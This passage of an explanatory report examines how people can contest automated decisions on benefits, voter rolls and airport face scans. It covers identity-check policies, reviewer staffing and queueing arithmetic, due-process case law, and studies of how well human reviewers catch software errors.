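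The US Labor Department has since helped some states offer identity checks at post offices, as an alternative to verifying online through Login.gov, the federal government's sign-in service. A post office is usually closer than a benefits office. However, people generally start the process online and bring a barcode to the counter, so someone without internet access may still need help before going.

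### Proving identity to Social Security

The Social Security Administration pays retirement and disability benefits to tens of millions of Americans, many of whom deal with it by phone. In March 2025 it announced that people would no longer be able to claim benefits or change the bank account for their payments by phone alone. They would have to prove their identity online or at an office. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate that more than 40 of about 1,200 offices would close, which would make office visits harder, though the advocacy group behind the estimate called the underlying government list unreliable.

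Before the rule took effect, the Social Security Administration (2025) exempted claims for disability benefits, Medicare and Supplemental Security Income, a program for poor people who are old or disabled. It reasoned that staff had several other chances to verify identity while deciding those claims. It then allowed other claims by phone too, but in April it began holding many of them for three days while software checked for fraud. Callers whom the agency found suspicious had to visit an office.

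The Social Security Administration's hold on phone claims for fraud checks was a clear practical penalty for choosing the phone. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reported that the checks found two probable frauds among more than 110,000 phone claims and slowed retirement claim processing by 25%. The agency dropped the hold in May.

The agency kept stricter checks on changes of bank account, where the case for them is stronger. A thief who redirects someone's payments gets money at once, and criminals can often buy the answers to the personal questions that staff used to ask. The agency estimated that its new tools had saved $19.9 million. It also said that up to 72% of people whose phone requests failed a security check did not try again, which it called a strong sign that many of the attempts were not legitimate. But some of those people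 may have been beneficiaries who gave up.

Social Security Administration's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes how the phone process now works:

1. A recorded message tells the caller to get a one-time PIN from the agency's website, then puts the caller in a queue for a callback.
2. An employee calls back and asks whether the person has an online Social Security account.
3. If so, the person signs in, generates an eight-digit PIN that lasts three hours and reads it to the employee.
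4. If the person has no account or the PIN does not work, the employee suggests going online, asking the bank to make the change or booking an office visit.

People who call to avoid the website therefore still have to use it. Creating an account requires uploading an identity document and taking a selfie through ID.me or Login.gov. In cases of "dire need", a manager can let someone who can neither get a PIN nor travel answer the old security questions instead.

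The agency expects most people who try to change their bank details by phone with a PIN to drop out and use another method. It estimated that each year about 529,000 people would succeed, about 26,000 would fail, and nearly 2.1 million (79%) would drop out. It assumed that a successful caller spends 11 minutes, including a six-minute wait, and that someone who drops out spends 32 minutes, including a 23-minute wait.

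These numbers are planning estimates, although the waits come from the agency's own records. They probably exaggerate the wait for people who go online or to their bank, because the agency applied the office wait to everyone. They are far too low for people who visit an office, because they leave out travel. Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026), which reproduces an agency statement, says that 15,000 Alaskans a year need a replacement Social Security card and that they often travel far, at high cost, to visit an office.

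In July 2025 the Social Security Administration planned to also require the PIN for four routine phone services, including changes of address and copies of tax statements. Its *Justification for Non-Substantive Changes for my Social Security* (2025) forecast that more than 3.4 million people a year would decline the PIN and go to an office. Kathleen Romig, a former agency official, said in AARP's *SSA Drops Proposed Restrictions on Some Phone Services* that her mother, who is nearly 80, uses a walker and no longer drives, would need someone to take her there and help her in and out of the car. AARP, which represents older Americans, had campaigned against the plan.

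The Social Security Administration then made the PIN optional for those four services. It promised on its blog that people who decline the PIN keep "full access to our services" by phone under the existing identity check. This comes much closer to a penalty-free opt-out, though calls may still take slightly longer without a PIN, since the agency also said that using one would shorten the call.

### Declining a face scan at the airport

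The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses cameras at more than 250 American airports to compare travelers' faces with their identity documents. Travelers may decline and have an officer check the document instead. TSA's written policy specifies, unusually, that declining takes no longer and that travelers keep their place in line.

Reports from travelers often contradict this. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) analyzed 420 survey responses about trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. Of the 237 people who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded, 29 did not and 13 were unsure. Another 174 never asked. Nearly half of those did not know they could, 48 said the camera had scanned them before they had a chance, and 35 felt uncomfortable or feared the consequences. Only eight gave no reason beyond not having asked.

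Twenty-seven travelers described extra manual screening after opting out, and the delay contributed to one of them missing a flight. At San Francisco's airport, an officer berated a traveler, who then waited about 10 minutes for staff to fetch the right equipment. Twenty-three people said officers had given them false information, such as that the scan was mandatory. In Las Vegas, by contrast, one officer said "That's fine", checked the traveler's license and let them through.

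The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that wants TSA to halt the scans, collected the responses through its website, newsletters and social media, so the percentages do not describe travelers in general. People with a bad experience had more reason to respond, and the group had taught some of them to ask to opt out. The survey is good evidence that some officers refuse or delay people, but it cannot show how often this happens.

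A less partisan source supports this. In May 2025 the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that TSA's signs and officers' instructions often failed to make clear that the face scans were voluntary, Biometric Update reported. One officer misinformed Senator Jeff Merkley, who campaigns on the issue. The board counted only 97 complaints about face recognition over about 10 months, but Buolamwini and colleagues pointed out that TSA's complaint system had no category for face recognition.

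Test travelers could settle much of this cheaply. An auditor could send pairs of testers through the same checkpoint, randomly assigning one to accept the biometric check and the other to decline it. The auditor could then time each tester from handing over the document to leaving the officer, and record any extra screening. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2025) announced an audit of TSA's biometric technology that January, which would be an obvious place to run such a test.

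A Senate bill reintroduced in 2025 would let TSA scan travelers' faces only if it told them that the photograph was voluntary and did not subject those who declined to discriminatory treatment or extra screening, according to Papers, Please! (2025), a website critical of traveler identity checks. Airlines opposed the Senate's effort to limit the scans. HSToday's *Modern Identity Checks at the Checkpoint* defended the present system, citing tests that put its accuracy above 99%. High accuracy is a good reason to offer the scan, but it does not address the privacy concerns of people who decline or affect how officers treat them.

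### Staff costs and fraud

A free opt-out costs the organization money. Software could verify 85% of Colorado's claimants without staff, while the rest needed a person. If the human route were equally quick and easy, more people would choose it and costs would rise. Social Security has been cutting its workforce from about 57,000 to 50,000, and Romig said it had moved some office workers to the phones to shorten phone waits. Without more money, improving the human route in one place can make it worse elsewhere.

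Fraud is the more serious objection, because thieves look for the weakest route. If Social Security let anyone skip the online check by answering questions whose answers are for sale, that check would protect very little. CPR News (2021) reported that Colorado's labor department believed by June 2021 that it had paid at least $22 million in fraudulent claims and stopped another $502 million. The $502 million may include claims from honest people who gave up. The same month, ID.me's chief executive said the country had lost more than $400 billion to fraudulent unemployment claims, but the House committees found that the company could not show how it had reached that figure. Insurance Journal (2022) reported ID.me's reply that it was premature to call the estimate too high while government audits continued. Even on much lower estimates, the losses were large enough to justify strict checks.

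But a check can be strict without being automated. Social Security Administration officials treat proof of identity at an office as equal in strength to proof online. ID.me's director of fraud, Taylor (2024), told Congress that the company verifies people by software, by video and in person. Its human referees also caught fraud that software might have missed. Some impostors wore masks on video calls. In other cases a scammer had persuaded a real person to verify a fraudulent claim, so the face and document were genuine, but the victim revealed the scheme by telling the referee that they had come to collect prize money.

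The long wait is also hard to defend as a deterrent to criminals, because it puts off the wrong people. A five-hour queue favors people with spare time and a reliable connection, which an organized fraud ring may have and Baine did not. According to ID.me, criminals stayed away because they lacked the necessary documents and did not want to show their faces to a camera when the company could pass the recording to the police. An office with a clerk and a camera can also check documents and record faces.

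Strict in-person checks still penalize people through the cost of travel unless the organization offers the checks near them or pays for the journey. Social Security has sent mobile teams to remote parts of Alaska to help people in person. These teams are expensive per person served, but otherwise residents must pay for the travel themselves.

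## How fast a human remedy must be

A human route can be free and easy to find and still be too slow to help. The White House wanted human consideration "conducted and concluded in a timely manner", so an agency that opens a case promptly and then leaves it unfinished would fail. How much time is acceptable depends on the harm. A remedy is fast enough if

notice + response + review + correction < time until irreversible loss

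where every period except the response, review and correction that follow notice starts when the software flags the case. The terms are:

- Notice: the time until the person learns of the flag, including printing and postage.
- Response: the time the person needs to understand the notice, collect evidence and reply.
- Review: the time the case spends in a queue, plus the time a reviewer spends on it.
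- Correction: the time until the new decision takes effect, for example when the money arrives or the name is back on the roll.
- Time until irreversible loss: how long the person can wait, counted from the flag, before losing something that a later correction cannot restore.

A voter needs a remedy before the election, whose date is known. For someone on benefits, the deadline depends on their savings, their debts and how long their landlord will wait for rent. Back pay replaces the missed benefit but does not return an apartment they have already lost. A three-week review can therefore be quick enough for one claimant and ruinous for another.

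In Nel's case, the slowest step was his response to the county's letter. His new passport arrived 50 days after the date on the letter, whereas the county answered his email in a day. He had until March, which was enough time. If the county had sent the letter in late January, he would still have been waiting for the passport on primary day. An earlier letter would have helped him then, but hiring more reviewers would not have made the passport arrive sooner.

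### How false positives create work

In large programs the review is often the slowest step, because software can flag cases much faster than people can read them. Suppose there are n cases. The base rate is b, the detection rate s is the share of fraudulent cases that the software flags, and the false-positive rate f is the share of honest cases that it flags. The number of flags is then

n[sb + f(1 − b)]

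A hypothetical agency screens 1,000,000 unemployment claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its software detects 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. It therefore flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims and 49,500 of the 990,000 honest ones, so 85% of its 58,500 flags are wrong. It also misses 1,000 fraudulent claims.

If each review takes 30 minutes, the flags require 29,250 hours of work. At 7.5 hours a day, that is 3,900 reviewer-days, so the agency needs 260 reviewers to finish in 15 working days.

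Honest claims account for most of this work, so the false-positive rate matters far more than the others. Cutting it from 5% to 1% would reduce the flags to 18,900 and the reviewers needed to 84. Halving the amount of fraud instead would reduce the flags only slightly, to 54,250. The usual way to reduce false positives is to flag only the more suspicious cases, which lets more fraud through.

An agency can also save work by reviewing only the cases of people who object. If one in five honest claimants objected and no fraudster did, 44 reviewers would be enough. But the saving would come from not reviewing the cases of the other 39,600 honest claimants, who lost their benefits and did not object.

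In December 2020, California hired a contractor to score nearly 10 million existing unemployment claims for signs of fraud, according to *The 2022-23 Budget*, a report by the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office. The state stopped payments on 1.1 million claims without warning, and at least 600,000 of them turned out to be legitimate. Spending half an hour reviewing each stopped claim would have taken one person more than 73,000 working days. Instead, the state told claimants to verify their identities through ID.me or lose their accounts permanently.

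### Why waits grow suddenly

The figure of 260 reviewers assumes that the flags arrive in one batch. When flags keep arriving, the agency also has to consider the queue. A result called Little's law relates its length to the wait:

L = λW

In Little's law (L = λW), L is the average number of cases in the system, λ (lambda) is the average number arriving per day, and W is the average number of days each case spends there. If 3,900 flags arrive each day and each takes 10 working days to resolve, about 39,000 people are waiting at any time. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explained that the law works because each case in the queue on a given day also adds a day to its own wait, so both averages come from the same total. The law holds whatever order the reviewers work in. An outsider who knows how many cases are open and how many arrive each day can therefore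 estimate the average wait even if the agency does not publish it.

Little's law does not predict how long the queue will be. For that, the simplest model has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and reviews of varying length. If ρ (rho) is the share of time the reviewer is busy, the average wait before a review begins is the average review time multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ). With 30-minute reviews, the waits in working hours are:

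| Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 4.5 hours |
| 95% | 9.5 hours |
| 99% | 49.5 hours, or 6.6 working days |

Raising a reviewer's load from 50% to 80% adds an hour and a half to the wait, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds more than five days. Cases arrive at random and sometimes come in clusters, which the reviewer clears during time that would otherwise be idle. Near full load the reviewer has hardly any idle time, so one cluster is still waiting when the next arrives. At 100% the queue never settles at a stable length.

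Green explained in *Queueing Theory and Modeling* that large teams can run closer to full load because another reviewer is likely to become free soon. In the example, 260 reviewers would be at full load handling 3,900 flags a day. With 270 reviewers sharing one queue, each would be busy 96% of the time, and the average wait would be under two minutes by the standard formula. With a single reviewer who was equally busy, the average wait would be 13 hours.

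So random clusters are a serious problem for a small county office but a minor one for a large state agency. A sustained surge can overwhelm the large agency, though. Suppose flags double to 7,800 a day for 20 working days. The 270 reviewers can complete 4,050 a day, so the backlog grows by 3,750 a day and reaches 75,000. Someone flagged on the last day waits more than 18 working days. When flags return to normal, the team can review only 150 extra cases a day, so clearing the backlog takes 500 working days, or about two years.

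Staffing for average demand fails because agencies can't save unused staff hours from a quiet month for a busy one. *Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System* (Green, Kolesar and Whitt, 2006) calculates the waits at a call center whose fixed staff can answer 1,800 calls an hour. Calls exceed that rate from 7:30 a.m. to 2:30 p.m., and the longest wait is about 42 minutes. The queue doesn't empty until about 5 p.m., two and a half hours after the overload ends.

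California's surge in unemployment claims lasted months. About 40,000 workers normally filed each week, but an average of 500,000 a week filed in the first two months of the pandemic. The California Legislative Analyst's Office reported that staff could review about 2,000 claims a day by hand when the pandemic began, but the department was sending them 24,000 a day from May to July 2020. The backlog peaked at 1.7 million claims that September. At 2,000 a day, staff would have needed 850 working days to clear it.

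Elections also bring surges, but their dates are known, so officials can hire and train temporary reviewers beforehand. An agency that cannot predict a recession can train employees from other departments to help. Green and colleagues described call centers that move staff from other work to the phones when calls increase.

A queue can also stop growing because people give up. In the surge above, the queue would level off if about 48% of the people flagged abandoned their cases. A manager who looked only at waiting times might wrongly think the problem was under control.

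### Protecting people while they wait

When an organization cannot review cases in time, it has four main ways to limit the harm. Each has a drawback, and the million-claim example can help estimate its size.

Continuing payments until a human reviews the flag postpones any loss of benefits without requiring reviewers to work faster. California's average unemployment benefit was about $330 a week, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022). If reviewers work steadily through the 58,500 flags in three weeks, the average claimant waits a week and a half. Continuing everyone's payments during that wait would give fraudsters about $4.5 million, and honest claimants would receive about $24.5 million on time instead of late. If the reviews took twice as long, both sums would double.

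These estimates assume that nobody changes their behavior, but thieves may file more claims once they learn that an agency pays first. In April 2020, following federal guidance, California began paying some claims before confirming that the claimants were eligible. According to a summary published by the California State Assembly, the state paid about $10.4 billion from March through December 2020 on claims it later decided might be fraudulent. About $1 billion of that followed the removal of a safeguard against paying people with unconfirmed identities. The $10.4 billion may include legitimate claims, since the California Legislative Analyst's Office noted that the state counted some people as fraudulent merely because they did not respond to a request for documents.

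The size of the first payment also matters. A temporary federal program let self-employed workers backdate their claims, so a thief's first check could be several thousand dollars. Fraudulent claims fell sharply after California stopped backdating claims automatically. An agency can therefore reduce the cost of interim protection by paying weekly and holding back any lump sum until a person has checked the claim.

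Interim protection can also leave honest people in debt. Someone who receives payments in good faith and then loses the review may have to repay them, possibly after spending the money on rent.

Checking before the decision requires staff to look at every flag, so it is worthwhile only if the flags are reasonably accurate. In the example, reviewers spend a little over three hours examining 6.5 flags for each fraud they find. A team appointed by California's governor found that the state's staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer review. At half an hour per flag, that would be 250 hours per fraud. The check also delays decisions for new applicants, and California's backlogged claims were at least three weeks late and often several months late.

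When a missed deadline leads to automatic approval, the agency bears the consequences of its own delay. Agencies can easily ignore deadlines that carry no such consequence. New York once required a welfare hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within 12 more. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court noted a concession at oral argument that officials did not meet these limits.

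Suppose the agency in the example has only 130 reviewers and approves any claim they have not reached after 15 working days. If they take the flags in random order, about 4,500 fraudulent claims go through. At $330 a week for up to 26 weeks, those claims could cost as much as $38.6 million. The agency could limit the loss by making the approvals provisional and continuing its reviews. Fraudsters might still flood the system to push claims past the deadline, and hurried staff might reject claims to meet it. Automatic approval is also unsuitable for decisions that cannot be undone, such as counting a ballot, because officials cannot retrieve the ballot once it is mixed with the others.

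California came close to this approach in July 2021, when the state began paying claimants before their eligibility interviews because the waits were so long.

Reviewing urgent cases first is the least expensive protection. If a tenth of the 58,500 flags are urgent, 260 reviewers can finish them in a day and a half, delaying the other cases by at most that long. Police dispatchers likewise send a car to a reported gunman before a noisy party. But if half the claimants qualify as urgent, the last of them waits seven and a half days. The agency also has to find out who is about to be evicted, and a priority request form favors people who know it exists.

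### Goldberg and Mathews

The US Constitution sometimes requires interim protection. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments bar the federal and state governments from taking a person's property without due process of law, and a benefit that someone is legally entitled to counts as property. Two Supreme Court cases established when the government must hear from the person before it stops paying. Neither case involved software, but courts can apply the same principles to an automated flag.

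*Goldberg v. Kelly* concerned welfare recipients in New York City. A caseworker who doubted that someone was still eligible discussed the doubt with them and then recommended ending the payments. If a supervisor agreed, the recipient received a letter and had seven days to ask a higher official for a review, but could reply only in writing. If the official upheld the decision, the payments stopped at once. The recipient could then have a full hearing, and anyone who won received the missed payments.

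The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the state had to hold a hearing before ending someone's welfare payments. Ending them sooner could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and having to search for food and shelter would make it harder to fight an appeal. Recipients had to be able to appear in person, present evidence and question opposing witnesses, and could bring a lawyer. The decision-maker had to be impartial and give reasons. The justices accepted that the state probably could not recover money paid to ineligible people in the meantime, but thought prompt hearings could limit the cost.

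Justice Hugo Black objected that the ruling would hurt the poor. If removing someone from the welfare rolls became slow and expensive, he argued, governments would investigate applicants exhaustively before admitting them, leaving needy people destitute while they waited. The objection is strong because interim protection helps people who already have a benefit and gives an agency a reason to be slower with everyone else. It is a less persuasive reason to allow sudden cutoffs, since a legislature can also set deadlines for deciding applications.

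Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend the same protection to disability benefits. Eldridge's payments ended in July 1972 after a state agency concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled. The agency had told him its reasons and let him respond in writing, but he could not have a hearing until after the cutoff. The justices weighed three factors:

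1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of additional safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

On the first factor, the majority reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. They acknowledged that workers waited more than a year after losing benefits for a decision following a hearing, but those who won would receive full back pay and might get other public assistance in the meantime. On the second, they thought doctors' reports were more reliable and easier to assess on paper than the disputes about honesty common in welfare cases. On the third, they expected most people to request a hearing if payments continued until it took place. Six justices voted to uphold the procedure and two dissented.

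According to Justice William Brennan's dissent, while Eldridge waited, the lender reportedly foreclosed on his home, the family's furniture was repossessed, and he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Back pay would not have returned the house, so he faced an irreversible loss in less than the year the government needed. The majority was probably right that most disabled workers had more to fall back on than most welfare recipients, but a rule based on the typical case does little to protect someone in Eldridge's position.

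The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Of the people who appealed past the first reconsideration, 58.6% won, while 12.2% of everyone whose benefits the agency had denied eventually won. The second figure fell to 3.3% if it excluded those who won at the first reconsideration, which typically took two months. The majority gave none of these numbers much weight, partly because people could submit new medical evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the original decision was wrong.

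### Applying the test to the million claims

Suppose the agency in the example wants to stop payments to all 58,500 flagged claimants and review their cases over the next three weeks.

The private interest lies between those in the two cases. Unemployment insurance does not depend on financial need, and its recipients can look for work, which Eldridge could not. A three-week wait is also much shorter than a year. But these recipients have just lost their wages, and the benefit replaces at most half of that income.

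The risk of error is far higher than in *Mathews*. Here, 85% of those who would lose their payments are honest, while the comparable figure in *Mathews*, among people who had been denied benefits, was 12.2%. The agency might point out that it wrongly flags only 49,500 of a million claimants, or about 5%, but that rate also counts the claimants it doesn't flag. A review before the cutoff would prevent most of these mistakes if the reviewers were accurate.

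Continuing payments during the reviews would cost the government fairly little extra, because it plans to review the flags anyway. It would mainly lose the $4.5 million paid to fraudsters, which it probably couldn't recover. If it paused payments instead, honest claimants would eventually receive their delayed $24.5 million. Continuing the payments is therefore worthwhile if each delayed dollar costs an honest claimant more than about 18 cents in late fees, interest on loans or other hardship. The delay could easily cost more than that for someone facing eviction, though it may cost less for someone with savings.

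The test therefore favors continuing the payments until a person has looked at each file. It probably does not require an oral hearing every time, since documents can settle most questions about identity or past wages. A dispute over whether a worker quit or was laid off is more like *Goldberg*, because it may depend on whom the decision-maker believes.

A wave of fraud could reverse this conclusion. If 10% of the claims were fraudulent, the same software would flag 90,000 fraudsters and 45,000 honest people. Paying the flagged claims on time would then send two dollars to fraudsters for every dollar to honest claimants. The agency would have a much better case for holding payments briefly, provided it had enough staff to keep the hold brief.

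Both rulings concerned people who were already receiving benefits, so they are less useful to a first-time applicant flagged by software. Due process also restricts only the government, so a private insurer's customers need a statute or contract term to get similar protection.

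## Whether human reviewers correct the machine's errors

A fast review helps only if the reviewer can tell when the software is wrong and is willing to overrule it. That takes four things:

- Independent evidence: information that the software lacked or misread, such as Nel's passport. A clerk who looked only at the outdated Social Security entry would have repeated the software's mistake.
- Time: enough to read the evidence. An insurer's doctor who signs a denial within seconds cannot have studied the patient's file.
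- Authority: the power to change the result, and not merely to pass on a complaint.
- No penalty for overruling: a reviewer whose manager treats every override as a mistake has a good reason to agree with the software.

### Accepting errors and adding new ones

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong flag, or to overlook a problem because the software gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to overrule software that was right. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured the resulting errors separately:

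undercorrection = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

overcorrection = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs

In the million-claim example, the software flagged 49,500 honest claimants and 9,000 fraudsters. If reviewers had an undercorrection rate of 20% and an overcorrection rate of 10%, they would leave 9,900 honest people without benefits and release payments to 900 fraudsters. Telling reviewers to distrust the software would probably mean that fewer honest people lost benefits but more fraudsters were paid, while better evidence could reduce both errors.

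### The case against relying on reviewers

Many governments required human oversight without checking that it worked. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasized officials' discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argued that the research supported none of these approaches. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often erred in the other direction, detaining defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release.

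Ben Green also worried that a human reviewer gives an agency an excuse to adopt bad software and a junior employee to blame when it fails. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before using an algorithm. He cited one exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect had overridden many of their software's errors.

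*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person produced worse results than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, and people with the AI were 69% accurate. At identifying birds, the AI was 73% accurate, while people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people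 who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

The pattern has continued into the era of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and code 420 newer papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison.

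Agencies still have good reason to review flagged claims. In the million-claim example, the software is right about 95% of all claims but only 15% of the claims it flags. A reviewer who sees only flagged claims has to be right more than 15% of the time to improve on the software, which should be easy with a few pay records and a phone call. The same reviewer might well do worse than the software if they checked all million claims.

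### Experiments with known errors

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for what counted, they caught only 31%. This is discouraging for benefits and voting, where a flag may look correct and still misapply a rule.

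Participants who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one accepted more errors than the others. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower. An agency creates the same incentive to agree when it makes reviewers write a justification only for overruling the software. Requiring a short reason for either decision would remove that incentive. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors.

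Experienced reviewers catch more of a machine's errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

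The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers would stop software from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. About a third chose without AI recommendations. Another third received recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from an AI that used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

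The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone slightly favored women, while those who used the discriminatory AI favored men. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, though, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues described as algorithm aversion. Reviewers can evidently absorb some of a machine's bias even when they ignore most of its advice.

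In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions turned out. Many real reviewers probably lack that feedback too, since they may never hear again from a person they wrongly refuse.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results on default judgments, which courts grant when the person being sued does not respond. In the experiment, 66 law students checked debt collection cases from Los Angeles against a list of legal requirements. Some had an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each requirement and highlighted the supporting passages in the file. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and about 26%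 faster. They accepted some of the assistant's mistakes but caught most of them, probably because checking a highlighted passage took less time than finding it would have.

### What laboratory tasks cannot show about officials

Officials may correct errors better or worse than participants in experiments do. Researchers usually give participants all the evidence, whereas an official can look for more, for example by asking an employer for a pay record. But an official may also rush because of a backlog, a supervisor or a claimant on the phone, pressures that participants don't face.

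*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that did find it had given online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a defendant would reoffend. Short study sessions also miss changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later returned to their old habits.

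In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm did not have, and to react less to striking events.

Bail judges also show how a penalty for overruling an algorithm might work. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases with and without a recommendation, and found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thought this was partly because the recommendation reduced the judge's liability for a mistake. If a released person commits a crime, a judge who followed the algorithm's advice can share the blame, but one who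 released the person against its advice takes the blame alone. A benefits reviewer who clears a flagged claim is in a similar position, because a fraud she lets through may end up in an audit, while an honest claimant she refuses may never complain.

The strongest evidence in favor of human judgment comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial, with a sample of 4,681, in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams could look up a risk score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen group of families. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

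The social workers in this trial had almost everything listed at the start of this section. They knew things about the family that the algorithm did not, had full authority to ignore the score, and discussed each case with colleagues. They had only minutes per case, but the score seems to have saved them some searching. Grimon and Mills estimated that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but could not test this directly. However, the workers were using the score to help make their own decision, which may be easier than reversing one that software has already made.

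### Reviewing every flag or only contested ones

With review on request, a person looks at a flag only if someone contests it, while mandatory review has a person look at every flag before it takes effect. The difference is large in the million-claim example. Suppose 20% of the 49,500 honest claimants contest their flags, no fraudsters do, and reviewers correct 80% of the wrong flags they see.

| | Review on request | Mandatory review |
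|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags reviewed | 9,900 | 49,500 |
| Wrong flags corrected | 7,920 | 39,600 |
| Wrong flags left in place | 41,580 | 9,900 |
| Correct flags reviewed | 0 | 9,000 |
| Reviews per correction | 1.25 | 1.48 |

Better reviewers would barely improve review on request, because even perfect ones would correct only 1,980 more wrong flags. Mandatory review would correct more wrong flags than review on request, even if hurried reviewers recognized only one in six.

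The 80% is an assumption, and reviewers might not do equally well under both arrangements. Someone who contests a flag usually sends evidence, while a reviewer who opens every file may find only the data that caused the flag. Under mandatory review, reviewers could also wrongly overturn some of the 9,000 correct flags. Mandatory review requires reading few files per correction here only because 85% of the flags are wrong. If 10% were wrong, reviewers would have to read 12.5 files for each correction, and review on request would be far more attractive.

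Ben Green objected that many people lack the means or the knowledge to request a review. The debt cases in Los Angeles support his objection, since only 6% of defendants respond. The court therefore has staff check unopposed claims. This is a form of mandatory review, although the claims come from debt buyers, not software.

Those checks have not worked well. Staff spend an average of four minutes verifying more than a dozen requirements, which is too little time for an effective review. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment and found six with defects serious enough to require rejection, but the court had not rejected any of the 92 on the grounds they examined.

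Agencies can combine the two arrangements by reviewing every flag before acting and letting people contest the result afterwards. At the rates above, the second stage would correct another 1,584 of the 9,900 wrong flags that mandatory review had missed. Neither stage corrects errors in cases the software never flagged. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues more generally that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent the reviewers are.

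### Why a reversal rate is ambiguous

Agencies often report how many results their reviewers reverse, but that figure cannot show whether the reviewers are any good. The reversal rate R is

R = wc + (1 − w)o

where w is the share of reviewed flags that are wrong, c is the share of wrong flags that reviewers overturn, and o is the share of correct flags that they overturn. Three very different agencies could report the same R:

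| Agency | Wrong flags (w) | Wrong flags overturned (c) | Correct flags overturned (o) | Reversal rate (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers | 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Bad software, timid reviewers | 60% | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| Reviewers who decide at random | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

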